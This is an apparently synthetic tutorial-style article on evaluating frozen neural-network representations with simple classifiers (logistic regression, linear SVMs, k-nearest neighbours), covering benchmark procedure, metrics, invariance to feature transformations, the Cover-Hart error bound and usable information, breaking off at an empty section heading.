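# Simple Classifiers on Frozen Features as a Benchmark of Class Information in Learned Representations

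## What does it mean to test a representation with a simple classifier?

A trained neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a recording, into a list of numbers. To judge how well these lists capture a set of classes, such as cats and trucks or healthy and diseased tissue, researchers often leave the network unchanged and fit a small standard classifier to the lists. They then measure how often the classifier predicts the right class for inputs not used in the fitting, and report the result as a score for the network.

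An *encoder* is a network that turns an input into a vector. The vectors it produces are its *representation*, or *features*, and the vector for one input is that input's *embedding*. A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. If photographs of cats land in one region of that space and photographs of trucks in another, a simple rule can tell them apart. The *probe* is the simple classifier that supplies this rule. The encoder is *frozen* if its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stay fixed during the test. The alternative, *fine-tuning*, trains those weights further on the new task, so it measures how good the encoder becomes after more training.

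A probe learns from inputs with *labels*, the classes that somebody has assigned to them. Researchers split these inputs into three sets. They fit the probe on the training set, choose its settings on the validation set and compute the score on the test set. The test set has to be separate because a classifier can score well on its training data just by memorizing it. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the closest stored point scores 100% on the points it stores, even if the features are random numbers. Researchers also need a validation set because, if they tried thirty settings on the test set and reported the best score, that score would be partly luck. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets aside 20% of the labelled training data for validation so that no choice of settings draws on the test labels.

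### The procedure in five steps

Suppose a researcher wants to test ViT-B, a widely used image encoder, on ten everyday classes.

1. Choose a labelled dataset. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs, 6,000 for each of ten classes, and comes with a standard division into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The researcher moves 10,000 of the training images into a validation set, which leaves 40,000.
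2. Extract one vector per input. ViT-B cuts a picture into patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each patch, so the researcher also needs a rule that merges them into a single vector. This merging is called *pooling*, and averaging is the obvious version. The training set is now a table with 40,000 rows and 768 columns, and the encoder's part in the test is over once the other two sets have gone through it as well.
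3. Fit the probe on the training vectors. A linear probe for ten classes has one weight per class and dimension plus one offset per class, 7,690 numbers in all. ViT-B itself has about 86 million.
4. Tune the probe on the validation data. The usual setting is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training set. The researcher fits the probe at several strengths and keeps the one that does best on the validation images.
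5. Score the tuned probe on the 10,000 test images.

Studies vary in how strictly they follow this procedure. For example, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) skips the search in the fourth step and uses one penalty strength throughout.

The encoder is usually trained on a different dataset from the probe. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. The encoder is trained on a large collection such as ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million images, and the probe is trained on the training part of CIFAR-10 and scored on the test part. They also resize and crop every test picture in the same fixed way, so that the same picture always yields the same vector.

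### The probes and the scores

Nearly all of these tests use one of three classifiers. *Logistic regression* computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. A *linear support vector machine*, or linear SVM, also uses weighted sums, but places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap on either side. *K-nearest neighbours*, or kNN, stores the training vectors and gives a new vector the most common label among the k closest, without fitting any weights. Logistic regression and linear SVMs are both called *linear probes*, and a class is *linearly decodable* if a linear probe can predict it from the features on held-out data.

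*Accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the probe classifies correctly. It is informative only relative to the *chance level*, the accuracy possible without looking at the input, for example by always naming the most frequent class. The chance level is 10% for ten equally common classes, but 90% for a test set of 90 healthy tissue samples and 10 diseased ones, so a probe with 91% accuracy on that set has learned almost nothing.

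*Macro-F1* is harder to inflate in this way. The F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of two fractions. The first is the fraction of inputs the probe assigned to the class that belong there, and the second is the fraction of inputs belonging to the class that the probe assigned to it. The harmonic mean is low if either fraction is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the tissue example, always answering "healthy" gives an F1 of 0.95 for the healthy class and 0 for the diseased class, so the macro-F1 is 0.47.

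*Cross-entropy* takes account of the probe's confidence. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct class, averaged over the inputs, and lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A probe that always gives the correct class a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes scores 3.32 bits. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy during fitting, although papers mostly report accuracy.

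### Why the classifier is simple, and the same for every encoder

Buchanan and colleagues describe linear probing as a measure of both how much information about meaning the features hold and how easily one can extract it. Only a limited classifier tests the second. A large neural network can learn to classify CIFAR-10 quite well from raw pixels, so if it served as the probe, almost any encoder that kept the picture roughly intact would get a high score, and we would learn little about the encoder.

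Using the same kind of probe, with the same data splits and the same tuning, for every encoder follows from the same aim. If only the features change, then a difference in score is meant to come from the features. (Whether it really does is a separate matter, since a probe can learn a certain amount by itself.)

In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) asked whether the features of deep networks separate objects as well as neurons do in inferior temporal cortex, the region at the end of the primate pathway for recognising objects. They chose a linear SVM because it "requires the representation, rather than the decision function, to 'solve' the problem".

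Their experiment shows that the method is general enough to use on a monkey's brain as well as on a network. The team generated 1,960 images from seven categories, such as faces, chairs and planes, varying the object's size, position and pose widely and placing it against unrelated backgrounds. They showed each image to two macaques 47 times, for a tenth of a second each time, and recorded the activity at 168 sites in the region. The average firing rates formed one vector per image, like the vector a network produces. They then trained the SVM on 80% of the images and had it classify the other 20%, repeating this over ten random splits. Chance accuracy was one in seven, or 14.3%. Of the three deep networks they compared, only a 2013 design by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus matched the cortex.

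Besides using the same classifier for every representation, Cadieu and colleagues had to account for neural recordings being noisy and covering few cells. They cut every representation down to 80 numbers per image and added matching noise to the network features. In their main analysis, which tracks performance as the classifier gains complexity, the same networks peaked above 0.5 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) with their full features, but stayed under 0.35 after the correction. A long vector did not help by itself either, since a simple model of early visual cortex produced 86,400 numbers per image and remained near chance.

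### How the practice developed

Neuroscientists had been using this kind of test, which they call decoding, for some time. Cadieu and colleagues cite work from 2005 and 2010 in which linear classifiers could often identify an object's category from the activity of inferior temporal neurons. Other researchers took this as evidence that the brain had done the hard part of recognition by that stage.

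In machine learning, *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) used a similar set-up to compare four methods that learn features without labels. It ran each method on small image patches and passed the resulting features to the same kind of linear SVM. The simplest method, K-means clustering, did best, with 79.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on NORB, another set of object images, both above all earlier published results. The number of features and how densely the method sampled the image mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. Using the same kind of classifier throughout made it possible to compare these effects. However, adding features also gives the classifier more weights to fit, which complicates the comparison. With 1,600 learned features, summed over each quarter of an image, the SVM has 6,400 inputs.

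Two years later, the features came from large networks trained on labelled photographs. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) froze a network trained to sort images into 1,000 categories, then trained logistic regression and SVMs on its upper layers. On Caltech-101, a standard set of object photographs, they used 30 training images per class, holding back five of them for tuning. Their best combination reached 86.9%, 2.6 points above a system using five hand-designed kinds of feature. The choice of classifier made little difference, since on the same layer without dropout, logistic regression scored 84.3% and the SVM 84.8%. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) trained a linear SVM on 4,096 features from another such network, using tasks increasingly different from the one the network had learned. They concluded that such features should be the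 first thing to try in most visual recognition tasks.

In both papers, good recognition was a large part of the goal. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the classifier only as a measuring tool. They fitted linear probes to the intermediate layers of a network and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. They attributed this to training, which requires linear separability at the last layer and so indirectly shapes the earlier ones.

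The method became a standard test with the rise of *self-supervised* encoders, which learn without labels, for example by producing similar vectors for two crops of the same photograph. Such an encoder doesn't output classes, so researchers have to attach a classifier before they can measure accuracy. VISSL's *Benchmark*, a documentation page for a self-supervised learning library, offers ready-made linear tests on more than twenty datasets, from ImageNet to satellite images, with recommended settings to make results reproducible. In a typical comparison, Buchanan and colleagues tested DINO, a well-known self-supervised method, against a simplified version called SimDINO. With the same ViT-B architecture and training length, the linear probe scored 76.3% on DINO's features and 77.3% on SimDINO's, while kNN scored 72.9% and 74.9%.

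By 2026 the test had become routine enough that researchers used it on networks with no connection to classification. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a network that predicts the activity of mouse neurons from video. They fed it 88 short clips of moving patterns, of 11 types, and used kNN with k = 3 to identify the type from each layer's activity. Accuracy was 41% in the first layer, between 52% and 66% in the later encoder layers they tested, 73% in the recurrent stage that follows, and 67% at the output, against a chance level of about 9%. The steady rise that Alain and Bengio saw does not appear here, which makes sense because the network was not trained to separate types of pattern in its last layer. The smaller differences deserve some caution, because a single clip changes accuracy by more than a percentage point and each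 figure is the best over many time windows, which slightly inflates the result for every layer.

In a more conventional case, *Less Is More* (2026) compares encoders for satellite images that were trained on different parts of a large archive. It runs both a linear probe and kNN, choosing the number of neighbours, the distance measure and the pooling on each dataset's validation set. The two probes largely agree, and under both, every encoder trained on a curated selection of images beats the one trained on the full archive. Such agreement is common but far from certain. On two sets of medical images, *DINO-MX* (2025) reports kNN ahead of the linear probe by 10 to 25% on the same frozen features.

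## How do logistic regression, SVMs and nearest neighbours read the same features differently?

When kNN beats a linear probe by a wide margin on the same frozen features, as in the *DINO-MX* tests on medical images, the gap must come from the classifiers. A linear probe learns directions in the feature space along which the classes differ, even slightly. KNN uses the distances between vectors as they are, so it does well only if inputs of the same class tend to be each other's closest neighbours. This can be true of features that a linear probe separates poorly, and false of features that it separates well.

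### The two linear probes

Logistic regression gives each class $c$ a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$. The probability of class $c$ for an embedding $x$ depends on the scores $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ of all $K$ classes:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot x + b_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot x + b_j)}$$

With $n$ training vectors $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, fitting the probe means finding the weights and offsets that minimise

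$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \lVert w_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the training data. The second is the *L2 penalty*, the sum of all squared weights multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the probe is *unregularised*, and there may be no best solution. If a linear rule separates the training classes perfectly, each doubling of its weights and offsets makes every prediction more confident and lowers the cross-entropy further. A positive $\lambda$ prevents this endless growth because larger weights increase the penalty.

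The linear SVM is simplest for two classes, with labels $y_i = +1$ and $-1$. It minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\bigr)$$

Each term in the sum is a *hinge loss*. It is zero if the training point is on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in absolute value, and otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The *margin*, which is the distance between the planes where the score equals $+1$ and $-1$, is $2/\lVert w \rVert$, so smaller weights mean a wider margin. For more than two classes, a common solution is to fit one SVM per class against all the others and pick the class with the highest score.

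The SVM's hinge loss and logistic regression's log loss differ mainly for points that are easy to classify. In a two-class problem, a point on the correct side with a score of 3 has a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of about 0.05. If the same point is on the wrong side, the losses are 4 and 3.05. Correctly classified points far from the boundary have no influence on an SVM and a small influence on logistic regression, while both classifiers penalise errors in much the same way. Donahue and colleagues found a difference of only half a point between them on the same layer, which is unsurprising given how similar the losses are. The choice matters more if the benchmark reports cross-entropy, because an SVM doesn't produce probabilities.

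### The nearest-neighbour rule

The usual kNN rule in this field comes from Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*. It begins with *L2 normalisation*, which divides each vector by its own length so that every vector has length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is their *cosine similarity*. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The rule then finds the $k$ training vectors most similar to the test vector, a set written $\mathcal{N}_k$, and adds up their votes. If neighbour $i$ has similarity $s_i$ and label $y_i$, class $c$ receives

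$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\,\exp(s_i / 0.07)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 for neighbours of class $c$ and 0 for the rest. The class with the largest total wins. The constant 0.07 is a *temperature*, and a lower temperature gives close neighbours more weight. At 0.07, one neighbour with similarity 0.9 narrowly outvotes four with similarity 0.8.

Wu and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.07 because they had trained their encoder with it, and they used k = 200 neighbours. The paper that introduced DINO, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), kept 0.07 without tuning it and found k = 20 consistently best. *Weighted Ensemble Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) tried five values of k from 5 to 100 and settled on 10 or 20. A temperature of 0.07 and k = 20 have since become conventions. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) uses both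 on the features of an image generator, comparing each of 50,000 test images with all 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

Many papers depart from the convention. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) gives every neighbour an equal vote and reports the better result of k = 10 and k = 20. *Less Is More* also uses equal votes, with k between 1 and 20. *SINDER* (2024) tries four values of k up to 200 and reports the best result. *Masked Swingers* (2026) searches the largest grid, with twelve values of k and twelve temperatures, and extends it whenever the best setting lies on an edge. It chooses that setting on the evaluation images themselves, which slightly inflates every model's accuracy. The kNN accuracies in different papers may therefore come from noticeably different rules.

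A simpler relative, nearest-centroid classification, averages the training vectors of each class and assigns a new vector to the class with the nearest average.

### What each probe ignores

Suppose we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$. This can rotate the space, stretch it in some directions and skew it, but it loses no information, since the inverse matrix undoes it. An unregularised linear probe can make exactly the same predictions as before. If the weights $w$ gave the right score for $x$, then the weights $(M^{-1})^{\mathsf T} w$ give the same score for $Mx$:

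$$\bigl((M^{-1})^{\mathsf T} w\bigr) \cdot (Mx) = w \cdot x$$

The offsets also absorb a shift in the features. The result of an unregularised probe therefore does not depend on whether a class difference accounts for most of the variation in the features or a thousandth of it.

A penalty on squared weights makes a linear probe sensitive to the scale of each coordinate. If one coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size, its weight has to grow tenfold to add the same amount to the score, and the squared weight in the penalty grows a hundredfold. The probe therefore relies more on coordinates with large values. For example, suppose class A has one training point at (0, 0) and class B has one at (1, 1). Penalised logistic regression and a penalised linear SVM both draw the boundary halfway between the points, at right angles to the line joining them, and a test point at (0.9, 0) lies on A's side.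 If the second coordinate is divided by ten, class B's point moves to (1, 0.1), the boundary becomes almost vertical and crosses the horizontal axis near 0.5, and the test point lies on B's side.

Setting the penalty to zero doesn't always restore independence from scale. On large datasets, researchers usually fit linear probes by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, and stop after a fixed number of passes through the data. The ImageNet probe in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, for example, has no L2 penalty but stops after 100 passes. If a coordinate is shrunk to a tenth of its original size, its contribution to the score grows a hundred times more slowly under gradient descent, because each step changes its weight by a tenth as much and each change in the weight has a tenth of the effect on the score. Stopping early therefore makes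 the probe rely more on large coordinates, as a penalty does.

Feature scaling therefore matters, and the usual remedy is to *standardise* the features by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Earlier work using linear SVMs had found that encoders trained without labels were weak at fine distinctions, such as those between models of aircraft. In *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022) put a batch normalisation step, which standardises each coordinate over small groups of images, before their linear classifier. Three unsupervised encoders then beat the supervised one on aircraft, cars and flowers. They suggest that scaling may explain the disagreement, because the SVMs may have worked less well with the way unsupervised embeddings are spread out.

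KNN with ordinary (Euclidean) distance gives the same predictions after a rotation, a shift or a uniform scaling, since none of these changes which training vectors are closest. Stretching a single coordinate can change its predictions. Unlike Euclidean kNN, cosine kNN ignores the length of each vector and is sensitive to shifts. Suppose a test point is at (1, 0), a class A point is at (3, 0) and a class B point is at (1, 1). The A point lies in the same direction as the test point, so cosine kNN predicts A. If we add 10 to every second coordinate, the angle between the test point and the A point becomes 11 degrees, while the angle between the test point and the B point is less than one degree. Cosine kNN now predicts B, whereas Euclidean kNN predicts B both before and after the shift.

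| Change to the features | Linear, no penalty | Linear, L2 penalty retuned | Euclidean kNN, equal votes | Cosine kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | same | same | same | same |
| Shift | same | same | same | can change |
| Scaling all coordinates equally | same | same | same | same |
| Scaling one coordinate | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Scaling each vector by its own factor | can change | can change | can change | same |

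The first column assumes that the fitting runs to completion and has a unique solution. Retuning $\lambda$ matters in the second column because doubling all the features has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by four.

Preprocessing changes which transformations of the features affect a classifier. *Masked Swingers* standardises each coordinate before normalising the vectors, so shifting the features or rescaling single coordinates no longer affects its kNN rule. But rotating the features now can, because the standard deviations depend on the direction of the axes. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines L2 normalisation with subtracting the mean vector, then measures Euclidean distance. The order of the first two steps matters, because subtracting the mean after normalising shifts every vector equally and leaves the distances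 unchanged.

### Where the linear probe succeeds and kNN fails

Four training points are enough to show kNN failing on an easy problem. Class A has points at (0, 0) and (0, 3), and class B has points at (1, 1) and (1, 2). The test point at (0, 1.2) belongs to class A. The table gives the test point's distance to each training point, first with the original coordinates and then with the second coordinate divided by ten.

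| Training point | Class | Original distance | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| (0, 3) | A | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| (1, 1) | B | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| (1, 2) | B | 1.28 | 1.00 |

With the original features, the closest point is (1, 1), so 1-NN wrongly predicts B. After the rescaling, the closest point is (0, 0), and 1-NN correctly predicts A. A linear rule that predicts A whenever the first coordinate is below 0.5 is right in both cases. A linear SVM with a weak enough penalty learns this rule in both versions, with a margin of 1. Standardising would also have corrected 1-NN's prediction here, since it stretches the first coordinate relative to the second and makes (0, 0) the closest point.

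Only the first coordinate contains information about the class, but the second varies more and so dominates the distances. In an embedding with 768 coordinates, many more irrelevant coordinates could have this effect. If an encoder recorded the background of a photograph in hundreds of coordinates and the type of animal in a handful, a linear probe could learn to give more weight to the handful, but KNN would tend to match a cat on grass with a dog on grass.

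### Where kNN succeeds and the linear probe fails

For the reverse case, place class A in two tight clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B in two around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the *XOR* pattern, in which the class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. KNN gets every point right, because each point's neighbours come from its own cluster. No linear rule can do so. Any linear score $f$ satisfies

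$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1)$$

since both sides equal twice the offset. To separate the classes, the left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, or the other way round. The best a linear rule can manage is three of the four clusters, or 75% if they are equally large.

If class A forms a circle of radius 1 and class B a circle of radius 3 around the same centre, the best straight line classifies about 70% of the points correctly, where chance is 50%. Euclidean kNN classifies them all correctly if the training points cover both circles densely. But the usual cosine version does no better than chance if the circles are centred on the origin, because L2 normalisation maps both onto the same circle.

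In both patterns, one extra coordinate would make the classes linearly decodable. For XOR it is the product of the two coordinates, and for the rings it is the squared distance from the centre. The original features already determine the class, but a weighted sum of them can't separate the classes.

A linear probe stays at 75% on XOR however many examples it gets, but kNN's scaling problem fades with more training data. With enough training points, some will lie extremely close to any test point, so stretching a coordinate no longer matters much. The course notes for Columbia University's *ELEN E 6880 Statistical Pattern Recognition* state that the choice of distance doesn't matter in the limit, but that a good choice lowers the error on a finite sample.

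### What 1-NN reveals about the lowest possible error

The behaviour of 1-NN with unlimited data also lets us estimate the *Bayes error*, the lowest error any classifier could reach on the same features. This error can be above zero because inputs from different classes sometimes have the same embedding, or because some labels are ambiguous or wrong.

Suppose 90% of inputs at some point in the feature space belong to class A and 10% to class B. The best rule always predicts A there and errs 10% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour of a test input there also has a 90% chance of belonging to A. 1-NN predicts the neighbour's label, so it errs whenever the two labels differ, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

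Thomas Cover and Peter Hart generalised this argument in the 1960s. As Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, summarise the result, the nearest-neighbour rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible method. The full version is slightly tighter. If $R^*$ is the Bayes error, $R$ is the large-sample error of 1-NN and there are $K$ classes, then

$$R^* \;\le\; R \;\le\; R^*\left(2 - \frac{K}{K-1}R^*\right)$$

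Researchers can measure the error of 1-NN but not the Bayes error, so the useful form is the one solved for $R^*$:

$$R^* \;\ge\; \frac{K-1}{K}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{K R}{K-1}}\right)$$

For ten classes and a 1-NN error of 0.20, the lowest possible error for any classifier using these features is between about 0.106 and 0.20, which corresponds to an accuracy between 80% and 89.4%. A classifier working from the original photographs might do better if the encoder has discarded information about the class.

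The bound is also used outside the testing of encoders. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses it to assess defences against website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which site somebody is visiting. The lower limit on the eavesdropper's error measures how much protection a defence gives. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses the bound to tell a developer whether a target accuracy is realistic before any expensive training. Its system computes the estimate on the features of many pretrained encoders and keeps the lowest value, since a poor encoder only makes a task look harder than it is. It uses one neighbour because finding a similar bound for more neighbours and more than two classes was then an open problem.

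With a finite sample, the error floor is an estimate, not a guarantee, as lecture slides from the University of Hildesheim (2008) explicitly warn. The usual problem is that 1-NN has not yet reached its large-sample error. Suppose that, with ten classes, its error would eventually fall to 0.20 but is 0.30 on the available data. The formula then gives a floor of 0.165, which makes a feasible classifier with an error of 0.12 appear impossible.

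How fast 1-NN approaches its limit depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For two classes, Renggli and colleagues' upper bound on the excess error includes a term proportional to $(k/n)^{1/d}$, for $n$ training vectors with $d$ dimensions. With $k = 1$ and 50,000 training vectors, this factor is 0.34 in 10 dimensions and 0.99 in 768. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for a typical embedding, but it describes the worst case. Convergence can be much faster if the vectors lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions.

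### What agreement and disagreement reveal

If a linear probe and kNN reach similar, high scores, the simplest explanation is that each class forms a compact cluster far from the others. A linear boundary can separate such clusters, and nearly every point has neighbours from its own class. *SINCERE* (Feeney and Hughes, 2023) trained encoders on class labels with two objectives that pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the linear probe scored 95.78% with the older objective and 95.93% with the new one, while 1-NN scored 95.53% and 95.88%. On CIFAR-100, the linear scores were 75.96% and 75.86%, and the 1-NN scores were 76.54% and 76.23%. The two probes differ by less than 0.6 points in every case. This agreement is close to a best case, because the encoders were trained on the same labels that the probes predicted.

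Once the classes are separate, neither score measures any further separation. In the same experiment, Feeney and Hughes measured each CIFAR-10 test image's similarity to the nearest training image of its own class and to the nearest one of another class. The gap between the median similarities was 0.27 for the older objective and 0.85 for the new one. The new objective's clusters were much further apart, but accuracy barely changed under either probe.

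When the linear probe and kNN disagree, the linear probe is more often ahead, especially on self-supervised encoders. Jia and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet for eleven encoders. The linear probe led by 4.1 to 6.1 points on the seven self-supervised encoders. On the four trained with ImageNet labels, results ranged from a 3.4-point lead for the linear probe to a 1.6-point lead for kNN. In the two cases where kNN led, Jia and colleagues used linear scores they had not produced themselves, so small differences in procedure may play a part. The blog post *Revisiting k-nearest neighbor benchmarks in self-supervised learning*, which takes its linear scores from the original papers, shows the same pattern with k = 50. The linear probe led by 1.6 points on a supervised ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and by 9 to 12 points on four self-supervised versions of it.

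Self-supervised training doesn't require an encoder to make ImageNet's categories the main source of similarity between images, even if its features record those categories well enough for a linear probe to find. Supervised training arranges features around the labelled classes, but its advantage in kNN classification can disappear on other classes. In Gwilliam and Shrivastava's kNN tests, the supervised encoder beat the best of six unsupervised ones by 9.7 points on ImageNet and kept a large lead on a set of North American birds, but trailed by 8.2 points on a set of flower species.

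These differences can change which encoder scores higher. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* compared three older self-supervised methods on the same small vision transformer, and their linear probe scores on ImageNet were almost the same: 71.8% for SwAV, 71.6% for MoCo-v2 and 71.4% for BYOL. With kNN, BYOL rose from last to first of the three, with 66.6% against 64.7% for SwAV and 62.0% for MoCo-v2. DINO scored well above all three with both probes. The paper also compared two architectures trained with DINO, using a tenth of the labels in Places205, a scene dataset. The ResNet-50 scored 1.3 points higher with logistic regression, but the transformer scored 1.7 points higher with kNN. Such reversals are most likely among encoders of similar quality. Over a wider range, the two probes can rank encoders almost identically, as they do in a comparison of 26 models.

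Wu and colleagues argued that kNN is the better test. They saw no clear reason why features from one training task should be linearly separable for another, unknown task, and thought that kNN might reflect feature quality more directly. On CIFAR-10, their best encoder scored 75.4% with a linear SVM and 80.8% with kNN. An approximation of the same training objective that needs less compute gave 64.3% and 78.4%, so the loss of quality looks large with the SVM and small with kNN. But this comparison favours kNN, because the training objective works on cosine similarities between images, which kNN also uses. The better choice depends more on what the features are for than on such scores. Searching a collection for similar images relies on distances, so kNN is the closer test. Fitting a classifier can correct a badly scaled coordinate, so a poor kNN score matters little to someone who plans to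 fit one.

A large lead for kNN over a linear probe, like the one in *DINO-MX*, may arise because a class consists of several separate clusters, as in XOR, or because the probe fits poorly due to badly scaled features, an unsuitable penalty or too little training. Refitting the probe on standardised features, with a wide range of penalties and enough steps to converge, helps to tell these explanations apart. If most of the gap disappears, it came mainly from the poor fit.

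## In what sense is the score an amount of class information?

On the XOR pattern, kNN classifies every point correctly, while a linear probe on the same features classifies at most 75% of them correctly. The score therefore can't be an amount of information contained in the features alone. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, depends only on the features and the labels, but it is of little use for comparing encoders.

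### Mutual information and the ideal observer

Mutual information starts from the uncertainty about the label $Y$ before anyone has seen the input. If class $c$ has frequency $p(c)$, this *label entropy*, in bits, is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

It is 1 bit for two equally common classes and log2 10, or 3.32 bits, for ten. Seeing the features $Z$ leaves an average uncertainty $H(Y \mid Z)$, the *conditional entropy*, and the mutual information is the reduction:

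$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

$H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the class that remains for an ideal observer who knows the true probability of every class given any embedding and has unlimited computing power.

No encoder can help such an observer. Whatever they could predict from the embedding of a photograph $X$, they could also predict from the photograph, by running the encoder themselves. This is the *data-processing inequality*, which holds for any function $g$:

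$$I(Y; g(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

An encoder can lose information about the class but never add any, so by this measure raw pixels are at least as good as any representation.

The measure doesn't distinguish good encoders from useless ones either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. There are countably many possible sentences but a continuous space of possible vectors, so two different sentences will almost certainly get different vectors (if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic). An ideal observer could then recover the sentence from its vectors, which means that BERT's output has exactly as much information about grammar as the text itself. A table that gave each sentence its own random vectors would have just as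 much, because those vectors would almost never coincide either.

Mutual information also doesn't explain how probe results change across a network's layers. If each layer is a function of the one before, its mutual information with the class can only stay level or fall with depth. But Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate with depth, and *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) reports that estimates from linear probes often peak in the middle layers. Both patterns must come from changes in how easily a linear probe can extract the information.

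*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power can break the encryption, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the topic of each message as the plain text does. But an ordinary text classifier can tell almost nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the text. A benchmark for encoders should give credit for a step like decryption, because a good encoder similarly puts information that was already in the pixels into a form that a simple classifier can use.

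### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replaced the ideal observer with a limited one, who has to choose a predictor from a stated set $\mathcal V$, the *predictive family*. An example is the set of all linear softmax classifiers, the form that logistic regression takes. Each predictor $f$ turns an embedding $z$ into a probability for every class, written $f[z]$, and it also has an answer $f[\varnothing]$ for when it receives no input. The observer's uncertainty without and with the features is

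$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\bigr], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\bigr]$$

where $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. Both quantities are cross-entropies of the best available predictor. The *usable information*, or V-information, is the first quantity minus the second. It is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that the best predictor in the family can remove by using the features.

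The family must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call *optional ignorance*. If any predictor in the family can output a distribution $P$ over the classes, the family must also include a predictor that outputs $P$ whatever features it receives, and when it receives none. Otherwise, receiving the features could make the observer's predictions worse.

A linear softmax with offsets meets this condition. Its output is $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$, or $\mathrm{softmax}(b)$ without an input. Setting every weight to zero and each offset $b_c$ to $\log P(c)$ makes it output $P$ for any input or none. Without offsets, the condition fails because zero weights give every class the same probability, even when class frequencies are unequal. Linear SVMs don't produce probabilities, so the definition doesn't cover them directly.

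Usable information is never negative, and it is zero if the features and the label are independent. It equals mutual information if the family includes every possible predictor. For the linear softmax family, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the label entropy, so the linearly usable information can't exceed the mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information, but it cannot increase mutual information. In the XOR pattern with each of the four clusters shrunk to a point, the label entropy is 1 bit and the position determines the class, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The best linear softmax, however, gives both classes a probability of one half at every point, because any slope in its scores would raise the loss on some points more than it lowered it on others. The linearly usable information is therefore 0 bits. If an encoder adds the product of the two coordinates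 as a third feature, a linear softmax can give the correct class a probability arbitrarily close to 1, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use the same idea to define when two representations are alike. The result again depends on the predictor family, since two representations can count as different with a rigid predictor but identical with a more flexible one.

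### Estimating it from a probe's cross-entropy

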